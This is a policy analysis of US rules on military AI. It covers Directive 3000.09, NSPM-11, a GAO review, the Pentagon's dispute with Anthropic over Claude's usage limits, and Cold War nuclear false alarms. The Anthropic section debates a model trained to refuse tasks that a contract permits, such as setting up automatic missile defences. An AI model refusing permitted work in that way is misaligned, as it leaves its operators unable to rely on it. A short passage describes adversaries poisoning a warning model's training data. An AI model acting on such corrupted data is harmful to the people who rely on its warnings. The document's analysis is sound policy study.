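The operator's controls must show clearly which actions he needs to take and which the system will take. They must also show the system's status and let him switch functions on and off. Such requirements could have helped on the Vincennes, where the identification supervisor did not notice that his transponder query was still pointing at the airfield. The services must certify that operators are trained in the weapon's capabilities. Operators and commanders must also understand its limitations, including what an enemy might do to it.

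These duties help a weapon carry out a commander's intention but do little to correct one based on a false belief. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Captain Rogers intended to hit the aircraft his ship was tracking, though one could argue that he never intended to hit an airliner. The missile hit the aircraft he had targeted, and testing the missile alone would not have revealed his mistake.

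### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

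At the first review, the officials must verify, for example, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, they need evidence from tests that operators can exercise that judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended. The weapon may need both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

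Semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode are exempt from these reviews. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and those that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations. Both kinds of operator-supervised weapon may target only "materiel", broadly equipment rather than people. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which might include jamming a radar. Exempt weapons must still meet the design, testing and training requirements and undergo a legal review.

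The exemption for defence makes sense, because a crew facing many missiles at once may have no time to approve each shot. But it also means a threat forecast can affect the use of force in another way. A commander may switch defences to automatic because of a forecast of an attack within the next 24 hours, and each later shot then involves less human judgment.

The service developing a weapon first decides whether the weapon needs senior review, because the service submits the request. The department's acquisition guidance must require the service to document any claim that an exemption applies. The service can ask the working group for advice, but the directive does not require it to.

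The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and a crisis would be an obvious occasion to do so. The waiver does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon and to design it for human judgment, but it has no stated time limit. The directive also excludes several categories, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyber weapons. Software that chose a foreign computer network and attacked it without anyone's approval would therefore not need senior review under this directive.

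### A missile, a target list and a forecast

Suppose the commander watching the coast of country B has three AI systems. The first is a missile that searches an area for B's rocket launchers and attacks any it finds. The second is software that spots launchers in satellite images and nominates them for a person to approve. The third is the forecasting model whose alert meant a 19% chance of attack within 24 hours. The nomination software has two columns in this comparison because its treatment depends on where the department installs it.

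| | Missile that picks its own target | Nomination software inside a weapon system | The same software at a headquarters | Forecast of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of weapon | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Probably none | None |
| Duties on design, testing, controls and training | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Senior review | Twice, unless waived | No | No | No |
| Must a person select the target under the directive? | No | Yes | Probably not | No, as it names no target |

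The missile counts as autonomous because the operator has selected a type of target, "any launcher of this model," rather than a specific group of targets. Russia's V2U drone may be a real example. Just Security cites reports that it can find and attack targets with no operator involved. However, *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, though Russia has come closest. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its closing pages refer to Russia's "fully autonomous systems" as already in the field. An American missile of this kind would have to meet almost every requirement in the directive, but nobody would have to approve the particular launcher it destroyed.

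The nomination software is the most awkward case because the directive's coverage may depend on where the software is installed. If the department builds it into the control system of a missile battery, the directive covers it, because semi-autonomous weapons include those that cue targets to an operator. Engineers must then test it in realistic conditions and design its screens so that trained operators can readily understand them. If the software instead runs at a headquarters, where staff approve a list of launchers and later assign aircraft to attack them, it probably falls outside the directive, which excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems". Some lawyers might read "weapon system" more broadly, since the directive relies on the department's general dictionary for the definition. On the narrower reading, the directive would require testing in the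 battery but not at the headquarters, although the same code could mistake the same crane for a launcher in either place.

Even within a weapon system, the directive requires only that operators keep control over the decision to select targets. It doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each target or require operators to open the original image. An operator who approves a whole list in a few seconds has formally kept control, even if the decision was poor.

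The forecast falls outside all three classes because it neither selects a target nor applies force. So the directive does not require anyone to test whether B could fool the model by staging an exercise, to show users how often the model raises false alarms, or to train a leader to read its output. The department's responsible-AI tenets are broader, but they come from a memo. A congressional auditor pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction".

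The directive does indirectly affect what a commander does with a forecast. If he fires a guided missile because of one, he must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But the public parts of those rules set no standard for forecasts either. The commander could therefore have extensive test results for the missile and none for the forecast that led him to launch it.

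This might be different if engineers connected the forecast to the missile, so that an alert above 80% launched the missile without anyone's approval. The model would then presumably be part of an autonomous weapon system, and the department would have to test it with the rest of that system. The directive does not require this test when a person must approve the launch. That is reasonable if the person can recognise a bad forecast, but nothing in the directive ensures that they can.

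### Can anyone check a flexible standard?

The United States deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. In 2016, its mission to the UN explained that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon's environment, according to Just Security. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while the crew of a drone searching a town for a single vehicle can usually wait and look again. A rule requiring approval for every shot might get the ship sunk, but one loose enough for the ship would be reckless in the town.

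The Vincennes incident also supports a flexible standard. The ship's captain personally authorised the shot, so a strict requirement for a human in the loop would not have saved the airliner, though better decisions by the ship's designers years earlier might have.

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department has met its own standard. Suppose one operator has ten minutes and the original images, while another has 20 seconds and a red icon. Most people would think the second operator had too little time and information, but the directive gives them no measure to show it. The directive also doesn't require the department to publish its approvals or waivers, so outsiders cannot use past decisions to work out what "appropriate" means.

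This objection is much stronger against the central phrase than against the rest of the directive. An inspector with access could check whether an operator can switch the weapon off, whether the testers used decoys and whether the crews had completed their training. A fixed rule for every weapon would be a bad one, but the department's exemptions already take context into account, for instance by treating defence against a massed attack differently from other uses. The department could similarly set minimum times or minimum information for different situations, and publish them unless they had to be secret.

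### Attempts to tighten the directive in 2026

Congress may make some of the standard easier to check. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise systems, stop them and take manual control. The systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would have to log failures and near misses. The bill would not define "appropriate" precisely, but it would give investigators evidence of what an operator had seen and what the system had done. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check the systems, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize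 uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

The bill may not become law. A procedural vote to start debate in the full Senate failed in July, and the House passed a separate version the same month. On 17 November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

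The proposed records could help with the nomination software because they would show why it put a launcher on the list. They would probably help less with the forecast, which involves no target selection to record.

Just Security's more modest proposal would keep the directive's structure but clarify what counts as a specific target group and how the definitions apply to newer systems. These include the systems used in what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents propose courses of action and can also carry out multi-step plans. According to the article, it is unclear how the directive would classify these agents. The 2023 text would seem to cover an agent that selects targets and launches weapons by itself, but not one that only advises. An agent that turns a commander's approval of a general plan into hundreds of separate attacks is harder to classify, because the answer would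 depend on whether the commander had selected those targets or only approved a plan in which the agent would select them.

CSIS would go further and extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands weapons and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that directs many drones at once. CSIS also recommends that the United States experiment with autonomy much sooner, so its proposal is not a call for restraint. The definition would cover command software that could run an attack unaided, perhaps even if staff currently approve each target, but not software that can only nominate targets.

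The forecast would also remain outside, because it cannot engage anything. Elsewhere the paper describes the new scope more loosely, as any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a forecasting model, but also software that schedules fuel deliveries. A rule for forecasts would probably have to start from their effect on a decision, because a definition of weapons broad enough to include them would also cover much of the department's other software.

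## US policy on military AI in general, and the dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so the main American AI policies that apply to a threat forecast are those for military AI in general. They cover both the forecast about country B and the software that lists B's launchers. They give little detail, and the most specific of them lasted less than two years.

### Five principles and six tenets

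In a February 2020 memorandum, the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles, under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that staff use appropriate judgment and care and are accountable for how they use a system. This leaves about as much room for interpretation as the directive's standard for weapons. "Equitable" concerns unintended bias, and "governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

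The principles of traceability and reliability would be more useful for a forecast. Traceability requires that the relevant staff understand a system's data sources and methods and can audit them. Reliability requires that the system have a well-defined use and that the department test it for that use. If a company tested its forecasting model on ordinary peacetime days and a headquarters then relied on it in a crisis, that would arguably violate the reliability principle.

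The deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles in May 2021 and added six "tenets" for putting them into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The tenets cover how the department should govern, test, buy and staff its AI. A 2022 plan then divided the work into 64 tasks.

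None of this is a statute, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it. Even so, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said in an interview carried by KJZZ that people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the principles mattered. The principles have more force for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile's targeting software, to be consistent with them. An engineer who ignored them while building the forecast would depart from a memo but would not break a directive.

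### The 2024 memorandum and its two lists

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. It applied mainly to government agencies rather than companies, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. A companion framework set out the detailed rules, including lists of prohibited and high-impact uses.

Some of the prohibitions were absolute. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, for example, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. The framework also barred agencies from removing humans from certain nuclear decisions. Other prohibitions were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if it had rigorously tested the system and if trained staff oversaw the estimates and answered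 for them. If it circulated an intelligence report based solely on AI output, it had to warn readers of this.

That last condition was close to a rule about forecasts. It would have applied to a briefing paper that contained only the model's alert. But the word "solely" left a large loophole, since an analyst who added a paragraph of his own could presumably omit the warning. Readers also would not have learned from the warning how often the model raised false alarms.

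A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks, for instance to national security or human rights. Examples included using biometrics to identify people in real time for military action, and producing finished intelligence solely with AI. Agencies had to assess the risks of such a system, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it in use, train its operators and have people oversee its decisions. They also had to guard against excessive reliance on it. An alert that led a president to strike first would seem to meet the definition. However, agencies could waive some of these requirements, and a president could revoke both the framework and NSM-25 itself.

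### NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, repealed NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

The new policy has four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove unnecessary barriers to AI and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
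- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where those don't fit.
- **Assurance:** systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. No company may be able to block, disable or degrade a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.
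- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

All four apply to decision support, because the memorandum covers AI throughout the military and intelligence agencies. Controllability is the most relevant to human control. The White House defines it as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action as needed. This works well enough for a drone that drifts off course. Staff can also monitor a forecasting model by recording its alerts and counting the false ones. But if a president orders a strike on B's missile brigade because of a false alert, nobody can undo the strike. The definition doesn't require a check before someone acts on the output. It also doesn't require a person to do the monitoring, so another AI model might be allowed to do it.

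Under the accountability pillar, commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but the obligations it covers concern only free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The memorandum's introduction praises the unbroken chain of command, and a commander who acts on a bad forecast still answers to his superiors in the usual way, but the pillar includes no guidance on how he should weigh the forecast.

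The memorandum also ordered two documents that could fill in some of this: a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the government has issued either. In June, The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* noted that the annex's contents were not public, so outsiders could not see any limits it might set on crisis forecasts.

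The governance policy could matter more. Its drafters are supposed to stay close, "to the extent appropriate", to the Office of Management and Budget's rules for civilian agencies, memorandum M-25-21. Those rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide for human oversight. Keeping these requirements would restore many of those from 2024, but NSPM-11 would let the drafters drop any they judged inappropriate for the military.

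The memorandum also called for standard testing methods and a training curriculum, each within 120 days. The curriculum must cover what advanced AI can and cannot do, which would help an intelligence chief who has to explain an alert to a president. Critics still see a retreat from oversight. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Washington privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. The administration would reply that delay is also dangerous if adversaries adopt AI faster.

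### What ten projects can show

GAO's review gives some idea of how the department applies its own tenets. Between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. Some projects identified targets automatically, while others processed surveillance or supported tactical decisions.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Four reported that none of the project's requirements matched the responsible-AI tenets. When GAO asked whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, seven said yes and three didn't know. Nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance.

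Any AI system for the battlefield carries risks, so the six offices that found some may have looked harder than the other four. The answers on monitoring are more troubling for forecasts, because a model's false-alarm rate can rise when a crisis begins, and without monitoring nobody would notice until several alerts had proved false. Czyz pointed out, however, that some projects were at an early stage, when officials might reasonably not know who would monitor them.

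GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more. If GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a share of about 7% to 65% across all projects. It didn't pick them at random, so the true share may fall outside that range. The organisations also supplied the answers themselves, before the policy changes of 2026.

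The survey was small, but it still shows a problem, because officials on at least four projects said they had no requirements that matched the tenets. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from a small site that tracks AI incidents, reports from the survey comments that the Marine Corps had no responsible-AI tools in its classified environment, where staff would presumably handle most threat forecasts. The Air Force complained that suppliers of proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms. An analyst would need that information to tell whether two models had been trained on the same images.

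GAO's findings on staffing are more reliable because they don't depend on the sample. The department had authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased.

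Owen Daniels, an analyst at CSET, told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026) that the shortage could make it harder to teach troops about AI, including when not to defer to it. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### Two limits in a contract

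By then, Defense Secretary Hegseth had changed what the department meant by responsible AI. GAO describes his January 2026 strategy as requiring responsible AI to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications. In a speech that month, he argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

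The department was already disputing such constraints with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It was also the first developer of frontier (most advanced) AI to put its models on classified government networks.

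In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The department still insisted on any lawful use, and Anthropic refused to lift the two bans.

On 27 February 2026, just before the war with Iran, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk in early March. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. No US company had previously been publicly given this label, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters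 report published by Newsmax. The laws behind the label are meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage and infiltration.

The department soon found other suppliers. The White House fact sheet mentions agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks, but doesn't describe the usage terms. Given the January strategy, the department presumably asked for terms allowing any lawful use, though the companies may have negotiated exceptions.

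### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
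| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation for now | 8 April: judges refuse to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: judge sets the designation aside | 25 September: judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the first statute did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She wrote that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently an Argentine site's copy of an ABC News report). The government maintains that it acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, not because of the company's opinions.

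The Washington case depended largely on the word "manipulate". The second statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, was manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word. The majority considered the company's motives irrelevant, though it had "no reason to doubt" its noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind.

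Because the second designation remains in effect, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, despite the ruling in California. The decision does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

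### May a supplier limit military use?

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, summarized the department's argument about authority when he said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of AI that it finds dangerous. Neither voters nor Congress can easily overrule a supplier's usage policy, and a different supplier might impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

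The government's argument about reliability is harder to answer. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, so an officer cannot simply override them in an emergency. Training is also imprecise. For example, a model that has learned to avoid autonomous weapons might refuse to help a ship's crew set up automatic missile defences, even if the contract allowed it. The Justice Department argued in court that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude, and might disable systems during operations. The majority in Washington considered such fears reasonable.

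Anthropic can reply that it disclosed its limits before anyone depended on them, which is the opposite of sabotage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that today's frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If he is right, Anthropic is like an engine maker that refuses to certify an engine above the altitude where it knows the engine fails. A customer who dislikes the limit can buy another engine. A company doesn't have to sell elected officials every product for every purpose, even if those officials have the final say over the use of force.

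In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the ruling affects other businesses because it gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives.

The department has a good case for buying its AI elsewhere, since it shouldn't have to depend on software that may refuse a lawful order. That alone doesn't make Anthropic a security risk, because the department could have let the contract end. But other contractors could still have built Claude, with its restrictions, into military systems. Requiring contractors to disclose and replace restricted models might have solved that problem without labeling Anthropic a security risk, but Hegseth determined that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

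### Whether the limits touched decision support

Neither limit would have applied to the forecast about country B, because forecasting an attack is not mass surveillance of Americans and a forecast is not a weapon. The limits also seem not to cover the software that lists B's launchers for a person to approve. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". In practice, US forces used Claude within the Maven system during the Iran war.

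Anthropic and the department could still disagree about borderline cases. If an AI agent turned a commander's approval of a general plan into hundreds of attacks, Anthropic might consider the agent part of a fully autonomous weapon, while the department might not. A warning system that searched Americans' messages for signs of foreign sabotage might fall under the surveillance limit. The restrictions that Anthropic says it had already given up may also have affected decision support.

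A supplier could, in principle, impose conditions on crisis forecasts that no public US rule requires. It could require the software to display its false-alarm rate beside every alert, or forbid customers to present an alert to a head of government without an analyst's assessment. But a customer could call such a condition a constraint on lawful use. If the supplier enforced it by training the model to withhold the alert, the Washington majority's reasoning could apply to that too. The supplier also risks losing contracts. Under NSPM-11, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend.

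## Nuclear warning and the rule that humans decide on launch

Governments and suppliers argue about many military uses of AI, but hardly any government publicly disputes that a person must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Few have made a similar promise of human control over the warnings that could lead to that decision. Warning computers gave false alarms several times during the Cold War, long before modern AI, and the officers on duty had only minutes to decide whether to believe them.

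### Exercise data on live screens, 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The data came from a test scenario that simulated such a strike. It had got into the live warning system, as GAO explained in a 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*

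A missile from a Soviet silo would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps ten. NORAD's officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and decided after about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, fighters had taken off, missile crews had gone on higher alert, and the president's airborne command post was in the air without him.

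The officers could not have recognised the error from the screens, because the scenario's designers had meant it to look real. They needed data that had not passed through the same computer.

Investigators never established exactly how the test data reached the live displays. The best-known story from the period is also open to some doubt. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a telephone call at three in the morning reporting a Soviet attack. In a second call, he heard that 2,200 missiles had been launched. Brzezinski reckoned that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide, and was about to call him when he learned in a third call that other sensors showed nothing. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which suggests the November alarm, but that alarm came in mid-morning, Washington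 time. Gates may have combined it with the next alarm, which did happen at night.

### A faulty chip, 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then many more. The numbers kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off from Hawaii.

NORAD's communications computer constantly sent test messages to the other command centres to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A failing chip, which reportedly cost 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos, and the system had no adequate check for altered digits. Officers at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose own screens were empty, and the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The fault returned three days later, while engineers were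 still looking for it.

All the command centres that received the false numbers got them from the same NORAD computer, so staff could not use one centre's screen to confirm another's. As with the forecasts about country B, a second report added much only if it was based on separate evidence, which the telephone call to NORAD and the sensor reports provided.

Engineers agreed that the chip was at fault, but there was disagreement about what the episode proved. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent an irrevocable mistake, though he expected other faults to cause false alerts in future. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater took a similar view in a report that October, which concluded that the people involved had correctly judged the electronic warning to be false.

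The same Senate report also records that in the 18 months to June 1980, officers conferred 147 times, or about once every four days, to judge whether something on their screens might be a threat. None of these alarms was an attack. If conditions had stayed the same, one could have said with 95% confidence that the next such alarm had at most a 2% chance of being real. Officers who knew this record had good reason to doubt their screens, but a crisis would change the conditions, and they would no longer know how far to rely on that record.

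### Five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift at the control centre near Moscow. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

Soviet ground radars could not yet provide an independent check, because they could not detect a missile until it came over the horizon, well into its flight of about half an hour. By his own account, Petrov told his superiors within about five minutes that the alarm was false, though he did not know that it was. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. The radars later detected nothing.

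Petrov compared the alert with what he knew about how a war would begin, as a well-informed adviser should. But his main reason for doubting it was that the reported attack was so small. If the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles, as NORAD's screens did in 1979, the same reasoning would have supported the alarm.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later, after a retired Soviet general made the incident public in the 1990s. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov alone prevented a war. Soviet commanders would probably have waited for the radars before any launch, and others in the chain would also have had to believe the warning. If so, the incident is less frightening, and the radars mattered more than Petrov did because they provided a second set of sensors.

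### RYAN, a forecast without a fixed deadline

RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme named after the Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", was much more like a modern threat forecast. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, launched it in 1981 to collect intelligence worldwide on Western preparations for a first strike. The best account of its computer model is in a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified most of the report in 2015.

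The model, which KGB analysts had begun in the 1970s, combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data into one score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. The analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, comfortably safe at 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was about 45. The Soviet leadership, the Politburo, received monthly reports based on the model.

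No component had failed, but the reasoning was flawed. The model compared the strength of two countries, and its users treated the result as a measure of whether one would attack the other. A country can fall far behind a rival that has no plan to attack it. The Soviet analysts chose weights that reflected their fear of another surprise attack like the German invasion that caught Stalin off guard in June 1941.

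The Soviet leaders had months to examine the number, but they had no good independent check on it. KGB officers abroad were supposed to provide one by watching for signs of war. Their instructions, which Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London, passed to British intelligence, included counting lit windows in government buildings at night and monitoring blood donation. East German files released after the Cold War contain a later KGB list of 292 such indicators. According to Gordievsky, officers reported alarming signs that they did not themselves believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could read these reports as support for its fears.

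Historians disagree about how much this mattered. In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. US intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not genuinely feared an attack. The 1990 board disagreed and thought the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. More recently, the historian Simon Miles has argued that RYAN was barely working in 1983 and that the war scare is largely a myth. Much of the evidence about the computer comes from intelligence sources that outsiders cannot check, and no public record shows that a particular score led the Politburo to a particular decision.

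### How AI could remove the second check

American practice draws on a principle called "dual phenomenology". Before officers treat an attack as confirmed, they look for it with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites, which detect heat, and radar. Reflections from clouds can cause a false alarm on a satellite but not on a radar. NORAD's commander must also tell national leaders how confident he is that an attack is under way, so one named person judges the evidence before the president has to decide how to respond.

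US commanders want AI in this process. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders handle more data and decide faster, but must never make the decisions itself. A model trained on how sunlight on clouds looks at that time of year could well have helped in 1983. In 1980, even a simple program could have detected that a missile count jumping up and down made no physical sense.

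A model might combine satellite and radar data before anyone sees them separately. The screen would then show a single warning that appears well supported, even though an error in the model would affect both sources. To catch such an error, staff would have to keep the original feeds available and know how to read them.

RSIS adds that such a model, like models that forecast war, would have few real cases to learn from, and that officers under pressure may rely on it too much. An adversary could also corrupt the training data so that the model ignores a particular threat, and the corruption might go unnoticed until the crisis had begun.

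### What American rules promise

The Biden administration made the main American promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy issued in October 2022. The review committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes this commitment and most of the later American statements.

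"Informing" covers what happens before the president decides, and "executing" covers what happens after. For a threat forecast, "informing" is the most important word in any of these rules. A satellite warning would surely count as informing. The forecast about country B arguably would too, if it reached a president who was considering nuclear weapons, and so arguably would advice from a language model of the kind researchers have tested in simulated crises.

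It is much less clear what the human must do. The Arms Control Association takes its definition of "in the loop" from the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, and that definition fits a warning no better than it fits a forecast. The requirement may be that an officer must approve each warning before it goes to the next headquarters. That might not have helped in June 1980, because the chip altered the numbers after they left the part of NORAD where an officer would have approved them. In November 1979, an officer who approved the picture on his screen without calling the radar stations would have passed on a false warning of an attack.

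RYAN would have easily met the same requirement, since people collected its data, chose its weights, wrote its reports and read them. But their involvement did not give the Politburo a separate source of evidence.

The posture statement is also only policy. The framework that accompanied President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI turned it into a rule barring agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing decisions on using nuclear weapons. This was the strongest American rule on warnings because it applied directly to the officials who would buy and install the software. But it was still a kind of executive order, and NSPM-11 apparently repealed it with the rest of the framework in June 2026.

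The repeal was probably not aimed at the nuclear clause. A month earlier, in its report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Trump administration had promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. So the policy survives as a statement to other governments, but there is no known public instruction on how agencies should follow it. Classified nuclear procedures may well include such an instruction.

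The 2026 wording also drops the 2022 reference to "all actions critical to" informing the president. A strict reader could conclude that the old version required a person at each critical step, while the new one requires only one person somewhere between the satellite and the president. But the drafters may have only wanted to shorten the sentence.

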